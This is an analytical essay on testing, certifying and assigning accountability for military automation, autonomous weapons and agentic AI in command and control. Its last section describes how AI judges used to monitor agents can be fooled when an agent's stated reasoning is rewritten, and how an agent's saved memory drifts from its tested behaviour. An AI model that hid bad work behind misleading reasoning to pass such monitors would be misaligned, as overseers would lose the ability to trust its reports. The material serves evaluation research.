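Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine, and algorithm aversion is unwarranted rejection of its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described that source as extensively tested or still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

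Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance that they would change an answer was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and experienced people are better calibrated.

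The curve alone doesn't establish this, because a change of answer can be a correction or a mistake. More direct evidence from the same study comes from people who had done badly in practice. Of their changes that either corrected or introduced an error, the share that were corrections rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased.

Telling participants that an algorithm had been extensively tested made them more likely to follow it, but mainly if they already trusted AI more than average. A certificate may therefore do little to persuade an operator who distrusts AI in general.

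The participants were also poor at identifying the aircraft. In untimed practice they averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, barely better than guessing between two options. People who can't do the task themselves have little basis for rejecting advice, so the results may not apply to trained operators.

The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested in 2025 were better at it, averaging 77 percent in practice against 52 percent for the comparison group of similar age and education. The easier rounds with advice from an algorithm gave these results:

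| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on bad advice (share of all trials) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch on good advice (share of all trials) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following bad advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for differences in practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested sources.

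Kahn and colleagues treat the second row as algorithm aversion, and they probably overstate it when they conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. They say they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but their total of 516 trials for the cadets is about the number of all easier rounds with an algorithm. The row therefore seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The researchers also caution that someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm.

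Participants in both experiments committed to an answer before they saw the advice, but a Patriot crew sees the machine's label first, which may make it harder to form an independent view. The experiments also leave out errors of omission, such as an operator missing a threat because the machine gave no warning.

### Designing a test of the team

The experiments suggest a way to test real equipment. Testers could put ordinary operators through a realistic scenario, have the machine make known errors, and count how many errors the operators catch and how many right answers they wrongly override.

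The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. Helmer and colleagues note that testers of AI typically run massive numbers of trials, but for most systems they can recruit tens of people at best. Suppose 30 operators each make ten decisions with a machine that is right 95 percent of the time. The machine will make about 15 mistakes. If the operators catch three of them, the estimate of c is 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 48 percent. With s at 2 percent, joint accuracy could then be anywhere from 93.3 to 95.5 percent. After 300 decisions, the testers still wouldn't know whether the operators and machine together were more or less accurate than the machine alone.

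Even that range is too narrow, because an operator who misses one kind of error will probably miss it again, so ten decisions by one person may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent trials.

Testers can get more data by planting extra errors. If the machine were wrong half the time, the same 300 decisions would include about 150 errors, enough for a much better estimate. But skilled operators would soon notice that the machine was unreliable and start checking everything, so they would catch a larger share of errors than in service. A compromise is to plant a few errors of the most dangerous kinds, such as misclassifying a friendly aircraft that is descending towards a battery. This could show whether crews recognise such cases at all, but it would not give an overall accuracy figure.

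Simulated operators would remove the limit on the number of participants, but Helmer and colleagues say that there is not yet a validated way to model people in this role. Human factors specialists can instead learn more from each participant. Eye tracking can show whether an operator looked at a warning before ignoring it, and questionnaires can record tiredness or overload. These measures help explain a mistake, though an operator can look at a warning and still misread it.

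How people use automation also depends on conditions. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that very busy operators tend to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it, and that frequent false alarms lead pilots to switch off critical alarm systems. A test on a quiet afternoon could miss both effects. Testers can add workload fairly easily, but long periods of boredom are expensive to reproduce. The paper proposes rating autonomous space systems on trust as well as technical readiness. Such a rating would need to measure whether users' trust is calibrated to the system's reliability, not just how much they trust it.

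Hawley recommends testing prototypes with expert operators while designers can still change the system. This is a good way to find bad controls early, but it does not replace operational tests with ordinary crews.

Sometimes the person's main decision comes before the machine acts. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes an imaginary drone operator who can let her drone steer itself into an armoured vehicle if jamming cuts the radio link. The drone's AI can't tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones, and dust may confuse it. Once the link is gone, she cannot abort the attack, so c is zero for the final approach. A test of this team should therefore measure how often operators switch on the autonomous mode in unsuitable conditions, such as near their own troops. The agency's working group says validation can and should include the operator.

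The result of a joint test applies to particular people as well as a particular machine. Michael Boardman, one of Helmer's co-authors, argues for retesting whenever a system's use or surroundings change, in the war zone if necessary. A change in the crew's preparation is also a reason to retest. The Army changed the team when it cut the training and experience of its Patriot crews after 1991, even where it left the equipment alone.

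## The argument for extending these practices to autonomous systems

No commander understands the workings of a pilot's brain, and few could follow a jet's flight software. They rely on both because institutions have checked them and named people to answer for them. Several writers on military autonomy conclude that an autonomous system could earn the same trust by going through the same process. Their argument needs three premises:

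1. Relying on existing military systems is reasonable because of the governance behind them, meaning the checks and the people who answer for the results. Users do not need insight into how the systems work.
2. Autonomous systems can pass through the same governance.
3. Once it has passed, an autonomous system supports as reasonable an expectation as an existing system does.

The argument needs the third premise because the same check can be informative about one candidate and not about another. At Malmstrom, missile officers who had copied the answers took the same monthly tests as those who had studied, but commanders could judge what an officer knew only from the honest scores.

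### Whose insight matters

The first premise is true of users, and the public seems to apply the same idea to AI. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) describes a 2020 survey of more than 2,500 Australians. They had little trust in AI systems, but they trusted research institutions and defence organisations more than anyone else to use them. The survey does not show whether that trust is justified.

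The premise is less true of the institutions, because the people who certify an aircraft have insight into it. Its designers can explain why the wing holds, and a reviewer can trace a line of flight software back to a requirement. Users who rely on the certificate depend on that insight.

Nobody can trace a pilot's decision to a written requirement, yet it is still reasonable to rely on a pilot's licence, so governance can work without engineering insight. But a pilot's examiners already know a great deal about people. Examiners of a system that learned its behaviour from data have no such familiarity with it, and no written requirement behind each decision. The first premise therefore supports the other two less than it seems to.

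### Australia's nine stages

In March 2019 Australia presented its "system of control" to a United Nations meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's report of the session, *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), Australia said the system "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls at every stage of a weapon's design, development, training and use.

Sanders, in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, explains the idea with a rifle. A soldier who fires one seems to act alone. But the government decided to buy that rifle, testers confirmed that it performs, lawyers confirmed that its performance meets the law, trainers taught the soldier its limits, and commanders issued rules on when to shoot. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, summarises the Australian stages in more detail. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented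 drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them:

| Stage | What people do | The radar-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Law and policy | Government sets priorities and legal limits | Ministers decide that the country needs to destroy air defences and may use uncrewed weapons to do it |
| 2. Design and development | Engineers build in safeguards | The drone can attack only objects that emit a listed radar signal |
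| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Testers measure reliability and lawyers review the weapon | Testers find that heavy rain confuses its sensor |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The service accepts the weapon and trains people to use it | Operators learn not to launch it in heavy rain |
| 5. Selection for an operation | Commanders choose which weapons to take | They choose the drone over a crewed aircraft |
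| 6. Weapon parameters | Staff set the limits for this operation | They set a search area, a time limit and a list of signals |
| 7. Training and certification before deployment | Units prepare for this theatre | Crews practise in similar terrain |
| 8. Controls on the use of force | Commanders issue rules of engagement and targeting directives | The rules state who may launch it, and when |
| 9. Evaluation after use | Analysts review what happened | They compare what it hit with what it should have hit, and report to the people responsible for every earlier stage |

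On this view, humans can exercise control before a strike instead of at the moment it happens. Sanders writes that with suitable design and controls on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Some legal judgements are hard to make in advance. Whether a strike is proportionate, for example, depends on its military value and the danger to civilians at that place and time. The proposed solution is to add a control beforehand that stops the weapon from attacking when nobody can assess those things. For example, a drone might be allowed to search a desert but not a town.

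Sanders, who served as a legal officer in the Australian Army, thinks the system is a useful starting point but lacks important parts, mainly a standard to test against. Testers can count how often a bullet hits a target at a given distance, but for the drone somebody must decide how often it may mistake one signal for another, and how reliably it must abandon an attack when a bus enters the blast area. These are policy decisions about acceptable legal risk, and Sanders says states have hardly explored them even for ordinary weapons.

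Risks that people accept at different stages also add up. Suppose that a weapon identifies its target correctly 98 percent of the time, detects nearby civilians 95 percent of the time and aborts when it should 99 percent of the time. If an attack requires all three, and the failures are independent, all three work about 92 percent of the time. The weapon would then fail in about one such attack in 13, even if the team responsible for each function had found its own error rate acceptable.

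Two of the system's strengths are also weaknesses. It mostly describes what armed forces already do, which makes it easy to adopt but also lets an organisation adopt it without doing anything new about autonomy. It also spreads control over nine stages, so people at each one can assume that legal compliance is somebody else's job, much as the Black Hawks' crews, controllers and fighter pilots each assumed that the others were following the written rules. Sanders proposes defining who is responsible for what across all the stages. This would help, but someone must also be accountable for the total risk, as British operating duty holders are for their aircraft.

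Sanders ended by telling Australia to fill the gaps, and it has filled some. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) cover military AI from research to decommissioning. The department's rules for the control software of uncrewed vessels (2024) require, for example, that the software accept commands from an authorised control system, which a tester can check in an afternoon. It is much harder to write a rule for how often a weapon may mistake a fishing boat for a patrol boat.

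### An aircraft without a captain

The Canberra Working Group, an international group of scholars and practitioners, met in Canberra in April 2019 to draft principles for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). It took no position on whether states should have such weapons. Its *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (2020) hold that the laws of war apply to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for their effects, and that their use should fit existing command arrangements and increase control over the outcome.

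To show how much would stay the same, the Canberra Working Group compared the checks before a bombing mission for three kinds of aircraft:

| | Crewed bomber | Remotely piloted aircraft | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Nine checks, including engine, fuel, sensors, navigation and software updates | The same nine | The same nine |
| Mission | Five checks: weapons, weather, intelligence, task and special warnings | The same five | The same five |
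| Programming | None listed | None listed | Operating limits and criteria for attack are in the system; backups work |
| Sign-out | Authorising officer signs the aircraft over to its captain | Authorising officer signs the aircraft over to its captain | Authorising officer signs the aircraft out and is responsible for all the checks |
| Last step | Crew walks to the aircraft | Crew walks to the ground control station | None |

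The first two columns are good evidence for continuity. When air forces moved pilots out of the aircraft, sometimes to another continent, the only item on this list that changed was where the crew walks. The group expects the move to autonomy to be similarly gradual, although it admits that nobody yet knows exactly what checks an autonomous aircraft will need.

In the first two columns, an officer hands the aircraft to a captain, who accepts it and then answers for the flight. The third column has no captain, so the officer signs the aircraft out without anyone accepting it. A person is still responsible, as the group intended, but that person's work ends at take-off. A captain who sees a school bus on the target bridge can call off the attack, whereas for the autonomous aircraft somebody has to foresee the bus and include it in the criteria for attack.

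The list also omits the most important check here, the pilot's qualifications, because an air force settles those long before the day of the mission. Fourteen of the 17 items for the autonomous aircraft concern its hardware or its briefing, and those checks would give the same results whether its judgement in the air was good or terrible. The table therefore supports the second premise for those 14 items but has almost no bearing on the third.

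Other principles partly fill the gap. The group wants more senior authorisation as the risk to civilians rises, and a limit on how long the aircraft acts alone, so that its effects stay reasonably foreseeable. An autonomous aircraft might then be allowed to act alone for six hours over open sea but only ten minutes near a road. This sensible limit resembles an operating envelope with time as one dimension. Somebody still has to find out how quickly the aircraft's behaviour becomes hard to foresee.

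### Borrowing the airworthiness system

In *Borrowing from Airworthiness*, Fugger (2020), a Canadian major who wrote the paper as a staff college student, goes further than the Canberra group and proposes new offices. In Canada the head of the air force is responsible for airworthiness overall. Under that officer, one authority is responsible for design and maintenance, another for flying and training, and a third for investigating when something goes wrong. Work that affects airworthiness must meet accepted standards, follow approved procedures and take place in accredited organisations, and only authorised people may do it. Commanders can still accept more risk for an important mission, but someone with formal authority must assess it and sign for it.

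Fugger would copy this structure for autonomous weapons. A senior officer would oversee the programme, which would cover only decision-making software because ships, aircraft and vehicles already have their own authorities. A civilian technical authority would confirm that engineers had built the software correctly. Fugger wants a civilian because few military people get the chance to master AI, and those who do soon change posts. About five operational authorities, for the navy, army, air force, special forces and cyber operations, would judge whether the system was right for the job. The scheme would also cover unarmed systems, because a rescue craft that follows a false signal can leave people to drown.

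Airworthiness certification has the great advantage of naming the people responsible, but it is poorly suited to systems that change. A certificate covers a fixed design, and Fugger concedes that a system which learns in the field may be less safe after a mission than before it. He proposes reassessing the risk and letting a commander with enough authority accept it, even if it is extremely high. But a commander can weigh a risk only if somebody can estimate it, and the last estimate was for a different version of the software. It would be simpler to stop the system from learning during missions and treat each later update as a modification. That would restore the conditions airworthiness certification depends on, though the system would lose some of the adaptability that makes learning attractive.

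Approving the software and the vehicle separately carries another risk. If the software authority assumes the vehicle still has a camera that the vehicle authority has replaced, each can approve its own part even though the weapon as a whole is unsafe.

In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, British researchers Spayne, Lacey and colleagues add a third test to the duty holder system as the Royal Navy uses it. The existing system requires that equipment be safe to operate and that people operate it safely. They compare this to British roads, where a car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence. An autonomous vessel is partly its own driver, so the third test is whether it is "safe to operate itself safely".

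Their example is a fire in a warship's machinery space. An AI calculates that the engineers inside can neither put the fire out nor escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. It seals the compartment and floods it with gas, killing the engineers but saving the ship. A chief engineer might or might not have done the same, and a court might one day ask for the reasons. The training organisation knows how to examine chief engineers but not training data, and the equipment authority's usual software ratings do not cover such a decision. The second premise is therefore false today, at least in the Royal Navy, though it could become true if the navy created the missing test.

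Spayne and colleagues propose that a system first receive interim accreditation for a particular environment, then full accreditation after long and consistently safe use, much as new drivers do. The navy could withdraw full accreditation at any time. But the fire in the example may happen once in a ship's life, so years of safe cruising would be little evidence of how the system would handle it. They accept that full assurance is impossible for novel situations and that some systems will never pass. They would ask at the start whether a task needs autonomy, and in 2024 they judged that buying systems meant to be autonomous as a rule was not yet viable. They were still testing their proposed model through interviews. In 20 interviews with people from the ministry and industry, most participants had confused automated systems with autonomous ones, which suggests that some buyers do not know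 which test they need.

### Orders written in advance

Autonomous systems can act too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that nobody stays alert. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggests that the commander make the decisions beforehand in an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

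A commander would first work with the system in simulation. Engineers would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds and speed up an underwater drone that spends weeks crossing an ocean, so that the commander could judge each decision at human speed. The commander would then sign a directive that covers:

- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it can work in
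- the missions it may carry out, within which limits
- the laws and rules that apply
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- safety procedures
- what happens to a damaged machine
- the records it must keep

One of Devitt's examples shows how much a commander must anticipate in such a directive. An autonomous vessel on a secret patrol passes a stranded boat full of civilians, and helping them would reveal its position. Before the vessel leaves port, the commander has to decide whether it should help in such a case, including how to weigh the mission's secrecy against the number of people in the water.

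The condition for responsibility also comes from medicine. A patient's directive carries less weight if doctors gave misleading or incomplete information, and Devitt argues that a commander who saw only part of the test results is likewise not fully responsible for what follows. This rule is useful because it creates a consequence for developers who withhold information. If it had applied when BAE Systems handed over the Nimrod safety case, the open hazards would have undermined the acceptance of that case.

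Devitt also reports a good deal of evidence that advance care directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. War is at least as changeable. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind or depart from its authorised actions. That helps only if the machine does stay within them, which a tester has to establish for a learned system. The harder problem, which the reply does not address, is a situation the directive does not cover. A doctor can then ask the family what the patient would have wanted, but a weapon out of radio contact cannot get further instructions. Also, unlike patients, who sign directives about their own bodies, the people a weapon might kill have not agreed to its directive.

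*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce such orders. A register would tie each AI system to a responsible person or organisation, and software would check the system's actions against legal instruments as it worked. A military mission plan could be one of those instruments. A legal review of a weapon would apply only to the registered state of its model, so an unrecorded update would not be approved. Software can easily check whether a drone is inside its permitted area, but not whether an attack is proportionate, and the proposal leaves lethal weapons for later work.

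### Certification in place of control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually demand "meaningful human control". Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the phrase is too vague and that such control is often an illusion. The phrase could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches until impact and can abort. People controlling weapons under pressure make many mistakes. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown.

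Cummings would replace human control with human certification at two levels. First, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Second, engineers certify the weapon's design by showing that it is significantly better than people in similar circumstances at identifying the target, reacting to events and following the rules of engagement. Cummings thinks forces would be obliged to use a weapon that passes. For example, a future missile might detect a child in the last seconds of an attack and divert, faster than any pilot could.

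By this test the Tomahawk cruise missile already qualifies against fixed targets such as mapped buildings. It can strike within metres from more than 1,000 miles away, and it doesn't get tired or frightened. But certifying the weapon doesn't make the first decision, what to target, any more reliable. In May 1999 an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because planners with faulty maps had confused it with a warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb hit the location the planners had chosen, and a Tomahawk would have hit it too.

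It is hard to show that a machine is better than people because nobody knows very precisely how often people make mistakes. Suppose trained crews misidentify two targets in 100 realistic trials. Their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent, so a machine with a 3 percent error rate might be much worse than the crews or more than twice as good. Even if the crews' true rate were exactly 2 percent, the machine would need 149 trials without a mistake to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was better. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than people on average might also misidentify ambulances more often than they do. The test should therefore compare machines and people separately on each type of mistake that matters most.

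Cummings also wants to end American weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. The makers usually know the most about a design's faults, so they should have a reason to disclose them. But harsh liability could also give them a reason to keep quiet, so the rule would work better if early disclosure reduced what they owed.

In 2019 Cummings thought no weapon that relied on machine learning to recognise moving targets could pass certification. Cummings's article described such systems as deeply flawed and gave the example of a vision program that recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but failed when they were tilted or overturned. It also stated that no force was then using offensive autonomous weapons in dynamic battles.

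Both statements are now out of date. Computer vision has improved greatly, and armed forces use it in combat. The philosopher Miller (2025) cites a UN report that a drone in Libya identified, tracked and attacked soldiers without human intervention in 2020, and notes that Ukraine now depends heavily on semi-autonomous armed drones. Forces therefore have to judge whether each weapon passes instead of assuming that none can. Cummings's other complaint, that engineers could not predict when a vision system would fail, concerns the limits of what testing can show about learning systems.

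### Why a pilot's licence says more than a machine's

Spayne and colleagues suggest that an autonomous system in use can earn trust much as a person does, because training and experience shape the behaviour of both. The most serious difficulty for this argument is that a system may lack abilities an examiner can take for granted in a person. A flying examiner can assume that any candidate would recognise a fire engine from an odd angle. The vision program in Cummings's article recognised fire engines in the usual position but not from an odd angle, so an examiner who treated it like a student pilot would have passed it.

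One reply is to test machines much more thoroughly than people. Testers can put a machine through millions of simulated flights, far more than any student pilot could fly, and the results apply to every identical copy, whereas examiners must test people one at a time. But identical copies also share their faults. If one pilot misreads a signal, the rest of the squadron may still read it correctly, while a fleet of identical machines will all make the same mistake in the same conditions.

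A better reply is to narrow the claim, so that a machine's certificate covers only tested conditions and the mission ends when the machine meets anything else. The machine would have to recognise untested conditions, or someone would have to keep it away from them. The third premise can then hold for a mine-hunter at sea, but hardly for a weapon in an unfamiliar city. Such a certificate would resemble one for equipment more than a pilot's licence, which covers situations that nobody tested.

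### Who answers for what nobody foresaw

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. If a machine learns, its makers and operators may be unable to do either, so it seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers did not intend the attack, its commander could not have predicted it, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

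According to the disarmament group Article 36 (2019), parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in 2019, as one of their guiding principles, that accountability cannot pass to machines. That principle does not establish who is accountable instead. The Canberra principles hold people responsible for effects that are intended or foreseeable, so the gap in responsibility concerns effects that are neither.

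Miller argues that commanders who deploy a weapon they know to be unpredictable are responsible for what it does, even if they could not have predicted the particular disaster. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share that responsibility. Miller calls this collective responsibility, but it belongs to the individuals involved, not to a separate group mind. Suppose an analyst identifies a man burying a bomb and an operator fires a drone's missile at him. Each acts only because the other will play a part, and both aim at the same result, so each is individually responsible for the killing, jointly with the other. Institutions can also create new responsibilities by designing a job that includes the duty to prevent a certain outcome. Punishment could then vary with each person's contribution, so a commander would usually face more than a subordinate.

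This deals well with recklessness, but less well with cases where everyone has been careful, the tests were good, and the weapon still does something no one had reason to expect. Blame may then be out of place, as it is when a well-made bomb fin snaps in flight. But a navy can hold a captain accountable for a grounding that happened while the captain was asleep, without blaming the captain. A similar rule for the officer who authorised an autonomous weapon could close the gap in accountability even when no one is to blame.

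Such a rule is fair only if the officer could have refused. Otherwise the officer becomes what Devitt, borrowing from the researcher Madeleine Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a system they had little power over. British duty holders have the right to refuse a risk, so their role would be a better model than that of the authorising officer in the Canberra table, whose listed duty is to make sure the checks have taken place.

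Miller does not think collective responsibility justifies every autonomous weapon. Miller would prohibit those that choose targets and that no human can override, but thinks weapons with an override may be acceptable in some conditions. In one case, too many aircraft attack at once for an operator to judge each one, but the operator can decide at the start whether to let the weapon respond. In another, a single attacker approaches near civilians, and the operator has time to press the button but not to make a reliable judgement. Miller thinks using the weapon might be justified even then, if the attacker would otherwise kill a great many people.

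The last case weakens the distinction Miller draws. Hawley argued about the Patriot's approval button that an override nobody has time to use well gives hardly more control than none. Deane-Peter Baker, a member of the Canberra group, points out in Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* that an override also needs a working radio link. An enemy will try to jam that link. Devitt's directives are meant for periods without contact, when Miller would not allow a weapon to choose whom to kill. Devitt and Miller agree that the people who deploy such a weapon must answer for it, but disagree about whether a decision made in advance, say a week earlier, gives humans enough control.

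### Decisions that some would not delegate

Some opponents would reject an autonomous weapon even if it passed every test. Many delegations at UN talks in 2019 held that only humans can comply with the laws of war (United Nations, 2019). Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people.

Miller supports this view by arguing that machines cannot make the moral judgements that the laws of war require, such as whether a military gain justifies the likely civilian deaths. The right answer depends partly on what is at stake in the war. A machine can only follow substitute rules that a programmer can specify, for example to shoot at two-legged figures who carry weapons, wear a certain uniform and stand apart from others. A soldier trying to surrender might match that description. Chess programs do well because the board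 and the rules stay fixed, which is not true of a battlefield.

The Canberra group replies that people, not the machine, make the moral decision when they set its limits and order its use. This works when they can settle the moral question in advance, as when they send a weapon against warships in waters with no civilian traffic. It works less well the longer the weapon is away, since the facts behind their judgement may have changed. Cummings replies that human judgement in battle is often poor, and that insisting on it will kill people whom a better machine would have spared. This is a strong answer to the objection that machines will apply the law badly, and tests can help to decide who is right.

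Others object that a machine should not kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, because someone ought to recognise the victim as a human being before taking a life. Test results do not bear on this objection, and neither does the extension argument, which concerns only whether people may reasonably expect a system to perform as certified. A soldier could be sure that a sentry gun will hit everyone who crosses a line and still think that no one should use it.

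## Where test evidence stops carrying over to learning systems and AI agents

The argument for extending existing checks to autonomous systems works only if good test results predict good performance as reliably for learning systems as for older ones. Tests do predict performance reliably for some autonomous systems. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon, gives the example of anti-lock brakes, which pump the brakes without waiting for the driver. The system compares a simple sensor reading with a threshold, so testers can try readings on both sides of the threshold and predict how it will respond to others.

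Engineers who have measured the load on an aircraft wing at 300 and 400 knots can often use physics to calculate the load at 350. They have no comparable theory for a program that learned to recognise vehicles from photographs, so they can't fill the gaps between tests in the same way.

### What changes between the test and the battle

An autonomous system's behaviour depends on its current inputs, memory, mission and available actions. Sparrow and colleagues say these combine in too many ways for testers to try even a representative sample. Random sampling would help if testers knew how often each situation would arise in service, but they probably don't, even when there is no enemy.

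The training data may also differ from battlefield conditions. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give the example of a vision system that learned mostly from desert terrain and struggles in jungle. Suppose it identifies 98 percent of vehicles correctly in desert and 70 percent in jungle. If nine-tenths of the test images show desert, it scores about 95 percent. In a campaign fought nine-tenths in jungle, it would be right about 73 percent of the time, even though nobody had altered it or made a mistake in the test. Reporting a score for each terrain would warn the commander, but testers can only break down results by conditions they thought to record.

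An enemy makes this worse by looking for mistakes. Suppose the system misidentifies one vehicle in 1,000, always because of an unusual pattern of netting. Once the enemy discovers this and puts the netting on every tank, the system misidentifies nearly all of them. The original error rate was accurate, but it didn't measure how hard the weakness would be to find.

Updates cause a different problem, because retraining adjusts the internal numbers that produce all of a system's answers. Teaching it to recognise a new vehicle can therefore make it worse at recognising one it learned earlier. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, observe that most existing standards assume engineers can settle the requirements, build the system, test it and then deploy it. That sequence does not suit a system that adapts in use, so they want checks to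 continue while it operates.

An AI agent's behavior can change even without retraining. Many agents save notes about earlier work and consult them later, so after a month in service an agent may respond differently to the same request, even though its model and software have not changed since it passed the test.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. Two months later, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether current methods could support such promises.

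They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed a dozen people who work on military testing, defence acquisition, AI evaluation or policy. For each practice they asked what it took for granted about the system under test, and they arrived at eight assumptions in four groups:

| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
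|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each | It combines tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs it will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | They know which systems it connects to | New tools and subagents can join after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
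| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour with no declared change |
| Stability | Its objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send one another free text that no specification covers |
| Supervisability | An operator understands it and has time to stop it | Its speed, opacity and delegation make both harder |

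Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak part of an assurance case for such systems is the argument linking the evidence to the claim. Testers may have a clear claim and genuine results but lack a good reason to expect the same behaviour in service. A programme can therefore meet every testing requirement without justifying much confidence.

Richard and colleagues' argument is persuasive, but they go too far in saying that the evidence itself is unaffected. Testers increasingly use one AI model to judge the work of another, because an agent can reach an acceptable answer by unacceptable steps. Richard and colleagues themselves cite a benchmark in which no such judge did well on every type of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. When a judge accepts bad work, the test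 evidence is itself wrong, as it was with the Mark 14 torpedo's depth recorder.

The study infers these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and of testing methods, without testing any agents. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The study is a good guide to where test evidence might not carry over, but it can't show how often this happens.

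### A fishing boat on the ninth day

In one of the study's five scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's shared picture of nearby ships and aircraft. It draws on radar, patrol aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports, and decides which source to query when something is unclear. It keeps its memory from one watch to the next, so each new officer inherits an up-to-date picture.

Suppose, to add invented details, that testers run the agent through 200 four-hour exercises, each starting with an empty memory, and it identifies 97 percent of vessels correctly. On the second day of a real deployment, it sees a vessel with its identification transponder off near a fishing ground. It infers that the vessel is a trawler and saves that conclusion to memory. On the ninth day the vessel is following the task group, but the agent still treats it as a trawler and sends the patrol aircraft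 to look at something else.

An officer who has just come on watch sees a fishing boat on the screen. Richard and colleagues point out that an officer in this position can't tell what the sensors observed from what the agent inferred. The agent also chooses where to look, which keeps it from finding the evidence that would correct it. Because nobody has changed the software, the navy's records still list it as the system that passed the test, and nothing prompts a new test.

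The 97 percent figure still correctly describes the exercises. Applying it to the ninth day assumes that nine days of memory make no difference, which nobody has checked. Richard and colleagues describe a way to check this, called state fuzzing. Testers would keep the sensor readings the same, change the saved note from "trawler" to "unknown" or "warship", and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

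More exercises would not necessarily show why an AI agent made a mistake. If testers jam the radar, the agent may also consult different sources, so a worse score could come from the jamming or from its choice of sources. To tell which, testers would need a record of everything the agent consulted.

Wiping the memory at every change of watch would restore the test conditions, but it would also remove the continuity the navy wanted.

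### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues find no support in the public record for a broad claim that such a system will behave acceptably. They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods mature:

| Claim | How testers could support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a limited role and setting | Declare the limits and sample within them | War is hard to describe in advance |
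| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good answer | Examine each step | Labour is expensive and AI judges make mistakes |
| Software checks critical actions before they happen | Write rules that a program can enforce | Mission goals are often too vague |
| Testers can tell real change from random variation | Repeat identical tasks to measure normal variation | A good average can hide instability on particular tasks |
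| They can find the cause of a change | Log and replay runs, and alter memory | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on the error | Trace and repair summaries and copies | Harm may occur before every copy changes |
| Results for single agents carry over to the team, within measured limits | Test and attack the assembled team | Methods are immature |
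| Testers can observe messages between agents | Record messages and deliberately distort some | Free text has no fixed specification |
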